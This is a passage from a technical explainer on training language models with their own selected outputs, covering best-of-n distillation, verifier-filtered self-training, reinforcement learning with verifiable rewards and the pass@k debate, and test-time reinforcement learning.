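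Adding the worst of the eight gives the training a contrast. Gui and colleagues derived how much best-of-n should change the odds between the best and worst answers. On average, the logarithm of those odds should rise by

(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

which is about 18.1 for n = 8. Training toward this number used the data much more efficiently, but it had a flaw. It constrains only the ratio of the two probabilities, so a model can satisfy it by making both answers less likely, provided the worst one falls further. The lost probability has to go somewhere, and in practice it tended to go to very long responses.

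BoNBoN combines the two methods, using fine-tuning to keep the best answers likely and the contrast to supply most of the information. With n = 8, it reached a win rate of about 85% from a single sample, compared with the 89% that best-of-8 gets in theory. Other methods that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers could match that win rate only with much larger side effects, such as nearly doubling the average response length. The same reward model ranked the training answers and scored the results, so the 85% measures how well the model learned that reward model's rankings, including any mistaken ones.

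### Repeated rounds in theory

A developer could in principle compound the gain by repeating the training, because the best of four best-of-4 answers is the best of sixteen. If each round reproduces best-of-4 perfectly and the selector always recognises a correct answer, a problem's success rate p becomes 1 − (1 − p)^4 after one round, and the next round starts from that new rate.

| Rounds with n = 4 | Matches | Starting at 10% | Starting at 1% | Starting at 0% |
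|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One attempt | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | Best-of-4 | 34% | 4% | 0% |
| 2 | Best-of-16 | 81% | 15% | 0% |
| 3 | Best-of-64 | 99.9% | 47% | 0% |

After three rounds of training, the model does as well with one attempt as it did with 64 at the start, and it keeps this gain in every later session. A success rate of zero never improves, because the selector has no correct answers to pick.

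In this idealised case, even a success rate of one in ten thousand would reach 34% after six rounds and 81% after seven. But in the first round, four attempts per problem would produce a correct answer to only about one such problem in 2,500. Even at a 10% success rate, all four attempts at a problem fail 66% of the time. Real training therefore depends on the model applying what it learned from the problems it solved to the ones it didn't.

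Limited data also reduces variety. If 5% of a model's correct solutions use an unusual method and the developer keeps twenty correct solutions, there is a 36% chance that none of the twenty uses it. A model trained to reproduce only those twenty would then lose the method. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the general point that diversity falls, on average, every time a finite sample replaces the distribution it came from. Keeping the older data alongside the new can prevent this loss.

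Good selection seems to slow the loss of diversity. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) tracked Self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's outputs overlap with one another. Self-BLEU rose from 0.32 to 0.64 when the model trained on its own unchecked responses, to about 0.40 when it trained only on responses whose final answers passed a check, and to 0.35 when the check also covered the reasoning.

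A model can have high average accuracy even when its answers have become less varied. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), models that learned from sampled correct answers had strong average accuracy, but their pass@k curves were often flat because their attempts had become so similar that making more of them added little.

### When training copies the selector's mistakes

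Training a model on selected answers puts the selector's errors into the weights, and replacing the selector does not remove them. If the model is frozen, each error affects only one answer, and the developer can install a better selector without having to correct the model.

The checker from the previous section passes every correct attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and then learns to reproduce the accepted attempts exactly, its success rate on a single attempt rises to 69%, the share of accepted attempts that are correct. But wrong answers that pass the checker also become more common, rising from 4.5% of all attempts to 31%.

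The effect of a second round depends on the kind of mistake the checker makes. If it errs at random each time it checks an answer, a second round removes most of the remaining wrong answers and raises the success rate to about 98%. If it always accepts the same wrong answers, perhaps because the tests miss a certain bug, a second round changes nothing, because all of the model's answers already pass, including the 31% that are wrong.

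Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, tested how much this matters by having a model write complete video games for the Godot engine. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, on 111 reference projects from ten kinds of game. In each round, the latest version made eight attempts at each training task. The team kept only the projects that launched without errors, added them to the reference projects, and trained again from the original weights.

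On 25 tasks from four kinds of game that were not in the training data, the share of the model's single attempts that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, then 30.9%, then 42.2% over three rounds. The share of tasks with at least one clean launch in 32 attempts rose from 84% to 100%, so here the model did not lose its ability to benefit from more attempts. Three repetitions with different random seeds gave similar results.

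This is good evidence of lasting learning. The model's weights changed, and it did better even with a single attempt. The gain carried over to new kinds of game and grew over several rounds. The later gains came partly from better training examples, not just more of them. When Zhou and colleagues reran the first round with the same number of projects, but took them from a later version of the model, 22.4% of attempts launched cleanly instead of 13.6%.

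Still, progress was much slower than the ideal, in which a model perfectly reproduces only its successful attempts and never fails on those tasks again. A game can launch and be bad, so a judge that played no part in training counted the projects that both launched and matched the description. These rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per hundred attempts.

Replacing the strict check with a lenient one erased the first round's gain. The lenient check only opened the project and ignored most errors, so it accepted 887 of 888 attempts. Of the 67 projects used for training under this check, 54 were broken. The resulting model produced projects that launched cleanly in 8.6% of attempts, no better than the 8.8% before the round.

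Zhou and colleagues could directly control the share of correct examples on programming problems, because hidden tests determine whether a solution is correct. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on 1,300 of its own solutions. When all of them were correct, its pass@1 on new problems rose by 7.4 percentage points. The gain was 3.6 points when half were correct and 1.9 when a quarter were, so it was roughly proportional to that share.

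Wrongly rejecting good solutions did much less harm. Hiding three quarters of the correct solutions from the selector made no measurable difference as long as enough remained to fill the training set, whereas making a quarter of the training examples wrong lowered the score by about 1.6 points. Drawing four times as many attempts added 1.6 points with a strict selector but had no detectable benefit with one that accepted partly working code. A strict selector is therefore better than a lenient one for training, even though rejecting correct answers might be a drawback for someone using best-of-n to answer a single question.

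A model can sometimes select its own training answers by checking them strictly. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) describes training another Qwen3-4B model on only those of its own answers that it judged sound every time it checked them. With eight attempts per question and five judgements at each stage of checking, the model's score on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition rose by 10 percentage points, or about three more problems out of only 30. The best settings also raised scores on two sets of coding problems, by 4.2 and 6.7 points.

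### Keeping a robot's gains

Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto (2026), in *Verify, Act, Distill*, measured directly how much of the gain from selection remains after training. They used SmolVLA, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs short sequences of robot movements. All the tests were in simulation.

During ordinary use, the model proposes eight movement sequences, and a separate verifier scores them by how close they seem to recorded movements from successful runs. The robot then carries out an average of the eight, weighted heavily toward the highest-scoring ones. This is a softer version of best-of-8, and it works because movements, unlike written answers, are numbers that a program can average. After ten runs of a task, the developer trains a small set of additional weights on the movements from the successful runs. The robot can then work without the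 verifier, generating one sequence at a time.

Hiratsuka and colleagues tried this with versions of SmolVLA that had trained for different lengths of time. The harder tests changed the conditions in ways the model hadn't seen. Success rates were:

| Version and test | One candidate, before | Eight candidates, before | One candidate, after training | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 steps, 40 standard tasks | 54.1% | 76.4% | 70.6% | 74% |
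| 10,000 steps, 40 standard tasks | 83.2% | 90.4% | 86.2% | 42% |
| 20,000 steps, 80 harder tasks | 38.8% | 48.9% | 45.6% | 68% |

In the last row, using eight candidates added 10.1 points, and the trained model kept 6.9 of those points with one candidate (the rounded rates in the table differ by 6.8). Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the share kept is uncertain. Performance improved on 36 of the 80 tasks and worsened on 15.

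Some of the benefit came from training on successful runs, without selection among candidates. When Hiratsuka and colleagues trained the 5,000-step version on successful runs it had made with one candidate at a time, it reached 63.7%, a gain of 9.6 points compared with 16.5 for the full method. Using the verifier added the other 6.9 points by producing more successful runs to learn from and improving the movements in them. Keeping only successful runs also helped, as training on all ten gave 64.4% instead of 70.6%.

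Each task got its own additional weights, and none carried over to other tasks, so the tests show only that the gains held up from new starting positions in the same task. On a set of 140 harder tasks, the 10,000-step version failed all ten runs on 66. That left no successful runs to train on for those tasks, so their success rates stayed close to zero.

Repeating the process did not produce the rapid growth of the ideal calculation either. Four rounds on 16 tasks gave a gain of 1.2 points with a standard error of 6.0, so it is unclear whether there was any improvement. When eight candidates were used again after training, the 5,000-step version reached 82.3%, compared with 76.4% before. The two more thoroughly trained versions did not improve on what eight candidates had already achieved. One possible reason is that the verifier had more trouble telling their candidates apart, ranking pairs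 correctly 72% of the time for the 20,000-step version compared with 82% for the 5,000-step one.

### Training for continued use of best-of-n

The methods described so far are meant to make the extra attempts unnecessary. If a developer plans to keep using best-of-n, it may be better to train the model for that. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) does this by rewarding the selected answer instead of each attempt separately.

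Training for best-of-n changes which problems are worth improving on. With 32 attempts and a perfect selector, raising the single-attempt success rate on a problem from 50% to 51% makes almost no difference, because the system already solves it nearly every time. Raising it from 1% to 2% increases the chance of success from 28% to 48%. Ordinary training treats the two improvements as equally valuable. Chow and colleagues' method gives more weight to correct answers on problems that the model usually fails, which encourages it to try different approaches instead of repeating its most common one.

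Chow and colleagues' method can also train a model to work with an imperfect selector. A learned verifier picks one of the attempts, but the reward depends on whether that attempt is correct. If the verifier picks a wrong answer, training makes that answer less likely. BOND has no such correction because it relies only on the reward model's ranking. However, Chow and colleagues' method needs a reliable way to check answers during training, even if none is available later.

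On MATH, the method raised the accuracy of a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters from 26.8% to 30.8% when the verifier chose among 32 attempts, and from 22% to 26% with one attempt. Choosing among 32 attempts therefore added about 5 points both before and after training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the verifier's scores did poorly, probably because the model learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

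A version of the method designed for perfect selection raised pass@32 on MATH from 60.0% to 67.0%. It also improved results on two mathematics benchmarks that were not used in training.

Chow and colleagues trained a model on one set of programming problems and tested it on another, HumanEval. Training for best-of-n raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards each attempt separately, lowered it to 59.8%.

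## Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Chow and colleagues saw pass@16 drop after ordinary reinforcement learning, and larger experiments have since found similar results. In these experiments, trained models did better with one attempt but sometimes worse with hundreds. Researchers disagree about whether such training teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

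The dispute concerns *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each attempt, usually by comparing its final answer with a known one or by running tests. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early models trained this way on a large scale. In this section, the *base model* is the model before RLVR.

### Learning from a group of attempts

A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The current model writes a group of separate attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then gives each attempt an *advantage*:

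(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If two attempts out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The updated model then writes new attempts. Like best-of-n, this method selects among parallel attempts, but it uses the result to update the model's weights, and the wrong attempts also contribute to the update.

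| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. But the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because every reward equals the average. Eight attempts all fail 92% of the time when the success rate is 1%, and 43% of the time when it is 10%. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, which would reduce the 92% to 53% but require eight times as many attempts.

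The older algorithm PPO uses a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory. GRPO also limits how far one update can usefully move the probability of any token, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, though many later versions leave out that penalty. The variant DAPO, which *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, trains only on groups that contain at least one correct and one wrong attempt. This avoids wasted updates, but the model still can't learn from a problem it never solves.

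In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%. The model's score also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark with no questions in the GRPO training data. The rewards came from a trained reward model rather than a checker.

### Better with one attempt, worse with hundreds

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues used pass@k to test whether trained models could solve problems that their base models could not.

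For mathematics, they compared four models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) to versions that other researchers had trained on GSM8K and MATH using GRPO. They also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models known for strong results on the AIME competition. The six benchmarks ranged from school problems to AIME 2024. They tested two more pairs of models on coding and one pair on mathematics problems that included images.

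Yue and colleagues gave both models in a pair the same prompt, without worked examples. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which cuts off the least likely next tokens. In the main mathematics tests, they drew 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem, each up to 16,384 tokens long.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but as k grew, the base models overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks. The results for code and images were similar. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the trained model's lead of nearly 30 points with one attempt disappeared at large k.

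A two-problem example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 50% to 90% and lowers it on another from 1% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from about 26% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the model is nearly certain to solve the first problem both before and after training, but its chance of solving the second falls from 92% to 23%. Average pass@256 therefore drops from 96% to 61%.

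In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, with eight attempts per problem at each visit, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
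| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps helped almost as much on new problems as on the training problems. The next 300 steps added 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the new ones, while coverage kept falling on both.

Five other algorithms gave similar results. Their pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, against 69.1% for the base model, so some lost no coverage. DAPO scored well with one attempt per problem but needed three to six times as many samples per training batch. Raising a trained model's temperature to make its answers as varied as the base model's recovered only part of the lost coverage.

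### Were the base models guessing?

With hundreds of attempts, a base model might reach a correct answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with success rates between 0% and 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had sound solutions for five of six problems, excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six.

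These samples are small, and judging the reasoning is difficult. One AIME solution that Yue and colleagues print as an example of correct reasoning contains two arithmetic mistakes. It adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, and the errors cancel to give the right answer. This objection applies less to the code results, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance.

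The base and trained models also solved mostly the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of about fifty coding problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model missed, and missed four that its starting model solved.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same for 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29. Much of the gain from short training runs came from learning to format answers properly, which raises single-attempt accuracy without improving reasoning. Longer training did more than fix the format, since another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even under lenient scoring.

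When Yue and colleagues tested distillation, they got a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k curve was clearly above the base model's throughout. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher can supply ways of reasoning that the student lacks, while RLVR, as currently practised, only makes a model use its existing ones more often. But a distilled model learns from its teacher's attempts, so this result doesn't show how much it could learn from its own.

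### Other subjects and longer training

Mathematics may be an unusual case because base models have already been trained on so much of it. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (predicting what a program does without running it).

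On AIME 2024, the curves for the 7-billion-parameter base and trained models crossed at k = 64, much as in the earlier study. The 32-billion-parameter trained model stayed ahead of its base model throughout the range tested. On Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, both trained models covered more problems than their base models. The smaller trained model levelled off at around k = 32, while the larger one was still improving at the end of the range.

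Cheng and colleagues suggest that training draws out existing skills in familiar subjects and builds new ones in unfamiliar subjects. To test this, they trained separate models, each on 3,000 problems from a single subject. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the training problems came from another subject. Scores in logic, simulation and tables rose substantially only when the model had trained on problems from that same subject.

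This is good evidence that the pass@k curves do not always cross. It is weaker evidence of a general new reasoning ability, because the training set included Zebra puzzles and the test used new puzzles of the same kind. Cheng and colleagues also found that a higher temperature or top-p raised the trained model's pass@k at large k, so whether the curves cross depends partly on the sampling settings.

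Improving a model in one subject can also weaken it in another. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems instead of the full mixture raised its AIME 2024 score from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered its score on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming problems, from 82.3% to 73.1%.

Another reply is that most experiments stop too early. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that prolonged training finds strategies the base model cannot reach even with extensive sampling. They added several measures to GRPO to keep the model exploring, including periodic resets of the reference copy.

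Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, a team that shares four authors with *ProRL*, tested the resulting models problem by problem. They counted problems that only the trained model solved (gained) and problems that only its starting model solved (lost). They drew between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark, and included larger models that other groups had trained:

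| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Two runs of the same model would also differ on some problems by luck, but the gains and losses would roughly balance. For the ProRL model, losses outnumber gains by more than three to one. Even so, an earlier ProRL version made clear gains on three kinds of puzzle, where it stayed ahead at the largest budget tested. One was a version of graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours.

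The same experiments show that training can be useful without increasing coverage. On another set of hard graph-colouring problems, the ProRL model solved 96% with one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model. With 2,048 attempts per problem, both models solved all of them. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, training raised single-attempt success from 4% to 28%. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the starting model reached 40% and the trained model 30%.

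Some of the apparent losses may come from lucky guesses. On AIME 2024, ProRL's starting model solved 93.3% of the problems with 8,192 attempts at each, while an earlier ProRL model solved 83.3%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would solve almost every problem with that many attempts. A model with more varied answers therefore has an advantage unrelated to reasoning. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false acceptances can matter with this many attempts.

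They also followed one model through 300 steps of DAPO training, using 256 attempts per problem. On a set of olympiad problems, the number it solved that it had not solved at the start fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number it no longer solved rose from 22 to 61. On two other benchmarks, coverage rose at first and then fell below its starting level.

### Adding a few solutions from a teacher

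A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so one remedy is to help it reach its first success. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) had the model attempt each training problem up to 256 times. They selected ten problems that it solved only after more than about 32 attempts, and ten that it generally failed to solve within 256. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these twenty problems, then trained it with ordinary GRPO on a range of harder problems. They ran the whole cycle three times.

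Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR left it 0.5 points lower. The base models failed on 538 problems in total, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

This shows that coverage can grow when a model gets a little outside help on the right problems, but not that it can grow without that help. The main comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from the effect of the choice of problems.

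The starting scores also look too low. Qwen2.5-7B began at 17.7% on MATH500 with one attempt, about half the 34.5% that Yue and colleagues measured. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 began at 0% on AIME 2024. The set-up may have held the models back, perhaps through the prompt or a length limit, and part of the gain could come from overcoming that. For Qwen3-8B on MATH500, ordinary RLVR beat the new method with one attempt (46.2% against 34.4%) and with 256 (96.4% against 94.8%).

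### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the choices within an answer that account for the improvement. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They then combined the two models. At each position, they compared the token each model rated most likely given the text so far. They sampled the next token from the base model as usual when the two matched, and used the trained model's token when the two differed. The tokens differed at only about 4% of positions, yet pass@1 reached 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training (the 95% interval runs from 77% to 109%).

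Simpler changes to the base model recovered much less:

| Method | pass@1 on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, using its own most likely token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model with the trained model's token wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" at certain points | 4.5% |

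The trained model almost always began with "Alright", and this word alone accounted for 35% of the gain. It also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" by a fixed rule made it perform much worse, probably because the rule interrupted reasoning that was going well. Most of the borrowed tokens made ordinary changes to the wording.

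The 4% figure can understate the trained model's role. In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed sixteen times, 9,099 tokens from the trained model changed the text, or about 240 per answer. Each one also affected everything the base model wrote next, and the average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. The experiment shows that the improvement is concentrated in a limited number of decisions, but not that the base model could have made those decisions itself.

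Zhang and colleagues also tested power sampling, which favours answers the base model already considers likely. On MATH-500 it raised pass@1 by 2.4 to 3.5 points for three base models, which was 18% to 27% of the gain from training. It gave no consistent benefit on AIME. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 9.6% with power sampling on the 2024 problems, against 10.0% with ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8% with power sampling, against 13.3% from always choosing the most likely next token.

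This limits what we can conclude from Karan and Du's results on MATH500, where power sampling nearly matched a trained model. On harder problems, making likely answers even more likely did not reproduce the gains from training. The 8,192-token limit may have contributed, since 22.4% of power-sampled AIME responses never reached a final answer, compared with 12.2% under ordinary sampling.

The combined model also had better coverage, solving 67.5% of problems with 256 attempts at each, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model fell just short of significance. Picking one of the two models at random to write each whole answer solved only 61.5%. The trained model's decisions can therefore be more useful than its own pass@256 suggests, although the combination must run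 both models for every token.

### Where the lost coverage lies

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that the losses are concentrated in "boundary" problems, defined as those the base model solves in about 0.2% to 10% of attempts. The base model rarely solves such a problem on a single attempt but has a reasonable chance of solving it at least once in 256.

With eight attempts per group, a problem near the lower end of that range almost always produces a group with no correct answers, which has no effect on the model. But updates from other problems change the same weights and push the model towards its usual approaches. A rare approach that works can therefore disappear before any group includes it.

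To remedy this, Zhou makes eight attempts at each training problem with the frozen base model. If none succeeds, training skips the usual GRPO update for that problem and penalises drift from the base model instead. The reported pass@256 on new Omni-MATH problems was 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for GRPO and 69.1% for the base model. Pass@1 was 29.0%, compared with 25.1% for GRPO.

These measurements are hard to trust. GRPO supposedly lost an average of 654 boundary problems but only 201 problems in total, even though the total includes the boundary problems. The pass@1 and pass@256 scores for the base model and one GRPO run also match those published by Yue and colleagues to the decimal on both benchmarks, even though Zhou describes a separate, much longer training run.

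The explanation is more credible than the numbers because it fits other data. When Yue and colleagues plotted success rates on Minerva before and after training, fewer problems had low success rates afterwards, while more had rates near 100% and more had a rate of zero. Arithmetic also supports the explanation, since a problem that the model solves half the time would have to become almost impossible before 256 attempts all failed.

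### Lasting improvement and new abilities

There is strong evidence that the single-attempt improvement lasts. Training changes the model's weights, and the tests give the model one fresh attempt at problems it did not train on. In these tests, Yue and colleagues measured a rise from 10.2% to 25.1%, and Zhang and colleagues a rise from 10.0% to 19.3%. Someone who asks the trained model a question once gets the benefit without needing extra attempts. The improvement counts as lasting learning even if the base model could eventually have found every answer, because whether an improvement lasts is a separate question from whether training creates new abilities.

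New abilities are harder to establish with pass@k. If a base model solves a problem once with sound reasoning, the problem was within its reach. Failure is weaker evidence, because even a model that fails many times in a row may sometimes succeed. At the usual 95% confidence limit, its success rate could be as high as 17% after 16 straight failures, and up to about 1.2% after 256.

*KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent trained with reinforcement learning solved tasks beyond its base model's capabilities. Among the questions that took the most steps, the trained agent solved, at least once, more than 20% of those the base model had failed in all sixteen attempts. But the base model might have solved many of these questions with more attempts.

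Using more attempts creates a different problem. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, unless the sampling settings exclude it. With unlimited attempts, even a very weak model would eventually write every correct answer, so no training could count as creating a new ability. A claim about new abilities therefore needs to state how many attempts are allowed. If training raises a success rate from one in a million to one in two, the user gains an ability that no practical amount of sampling could have provided.

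Pass@k also measures only whether a model solves a problem, so a model could learn a better way to solve a problem it already solved and its coverage would stay the same. Lower coverage doesn't prove that training destroyed useful knowledge either, since Zhang and colleagues' combined model covered more problems than the trained model whose tokens it used.

### From small open models to frontier models

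Most of the models in these comparisons had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Many belonged to the Qwen family, and most of the tests were in mathematics. Outside researchers can study such models because both the base and the trained weights are available. The results come from particular training recipes applied to fairly small models, so they don't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

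The evidence about model size is mixed. Cheng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model kept its lead on AIME 2024, and Wu and colleagues found smaller net losses in the 14-billion-parameter models than in the ProRL model. But Yue and colleagues found that 32-billion-parameter base models overtook their trained versions. The studies used different training data and sampling settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

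Stronger base models may gain more because they solve more of their hard training problems at least occasionally, so fewer groups of answers are all wrong. If training raises a problem's success rate from 1% to 10%, the share of groups that are all wrong drops from 92% to 43%, and the problem starts to provide regular feedback. A developer with a large supply of problems could keep adding harder ones as the model improves. Experiments on small models rarely test this because most use a fixed set of problems.

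Frontier models now solve problems that earlier ones could not, as rising FrontierMath scores show. But successive frontier models also differ in size, pretraining and data, so we can't tell from these scores how much reinforcement learning contributed. Measuring that would require testing the same frontier model before and after reinforcement learning, with many attempts at problems whose answers are hard to guess.

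## Training on unlabelled test questions

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems needs a known answer or a set of tests for every problem, and new questions usually come with neither. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the answer key with a majority vote among the model's own answers. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions without seeing their answers.

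### How TTRL works

For each question, the model writes 64 attempts. A program extracts the final answer from each one and finds the most common answer. Attempts that match it get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. To save computation, training uses only 32 of the 64 attempts. GRPO, which reinforces attempts that score above their group's average, then updates the weights. The next time the question comes up, the updated model writes 64 new attempts, and the program again finds the most common answer. Zuo and colleagues went through the 500 problems of MATH-500 ten times, the problems of AMC (a US school competition) thirty times, and the thirty problems of AIME 2024 eighty times.

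If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, about six of the 64 attempts will be right. When the wrong attempts are spread over dozens of different answers, six may be enough to make the right answer the most common one, and training then raises the model's success rate. If twenty attempts give the same wrong answer, training rewards that answer and lowers the success rate.

Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark, then measured its average accuracy over sixteen single attempts per question. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The scores, in percent, before and after training were:

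| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

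The gains in mathematics are large, even with a single attempt per question. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model did almost as well as a copy trained on the same questions with the true answers. But the model was tested on the questions it had practised on, so these scores don't show whether it got better at new ones.

### What the model learned from its own votes

Zuo and colleagues report that TTRL raised models' single-attempt accuracy above the accuracy of their original majority votes. On AMC, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average single-attempt accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its original sixteen-attempt vote. The 7-billion-parameter model's single attempts also beat its original 64-attempt vote on every benchmark tested. The original vote's accuracy looks like a natural ceiling if a developer collects the majority answers once and fine-tunes the model on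 them, but in TTRL the vote changes during training. What the model learns on one question can change its answers to another, and the next vote on the second question may then be right.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison less favourable to TTRL. Voting over sixteen attempts from the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 19.2% on AIME 2024 and 49.4% on AMC, compared with 15.8% and 48.9% for a single attempt after TTRL. TTRL scored higher only on MATH-500, by 73.0% to 65.0%. The vote used 37 times as many tokens as a single answer, more than the sixteen times that answers of ordinary length would need, so the untrained model may have had more room to finish its reasoning. Whether TTRL beats voting with the untrained model seems to depend on the voting setup.

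At the start of a run with the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose a model attempts a question ten times, answers 12 three times, and gives seven different wrong answers the other times. The vote makes 12 the label. Even if 12 is wrong, the other seven attempts correctly get a reward of zero, so seven of the ten rewards are correct.

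However, the 92% figure overstates the quality of the training signal, because whenever the label is wrong, every attempt that gets a reward of 1 is wrong too. On well over half of the AIME questions, training initially made wrong answers more likely, so something other than rewarding correct answers must explain part of the improvement.

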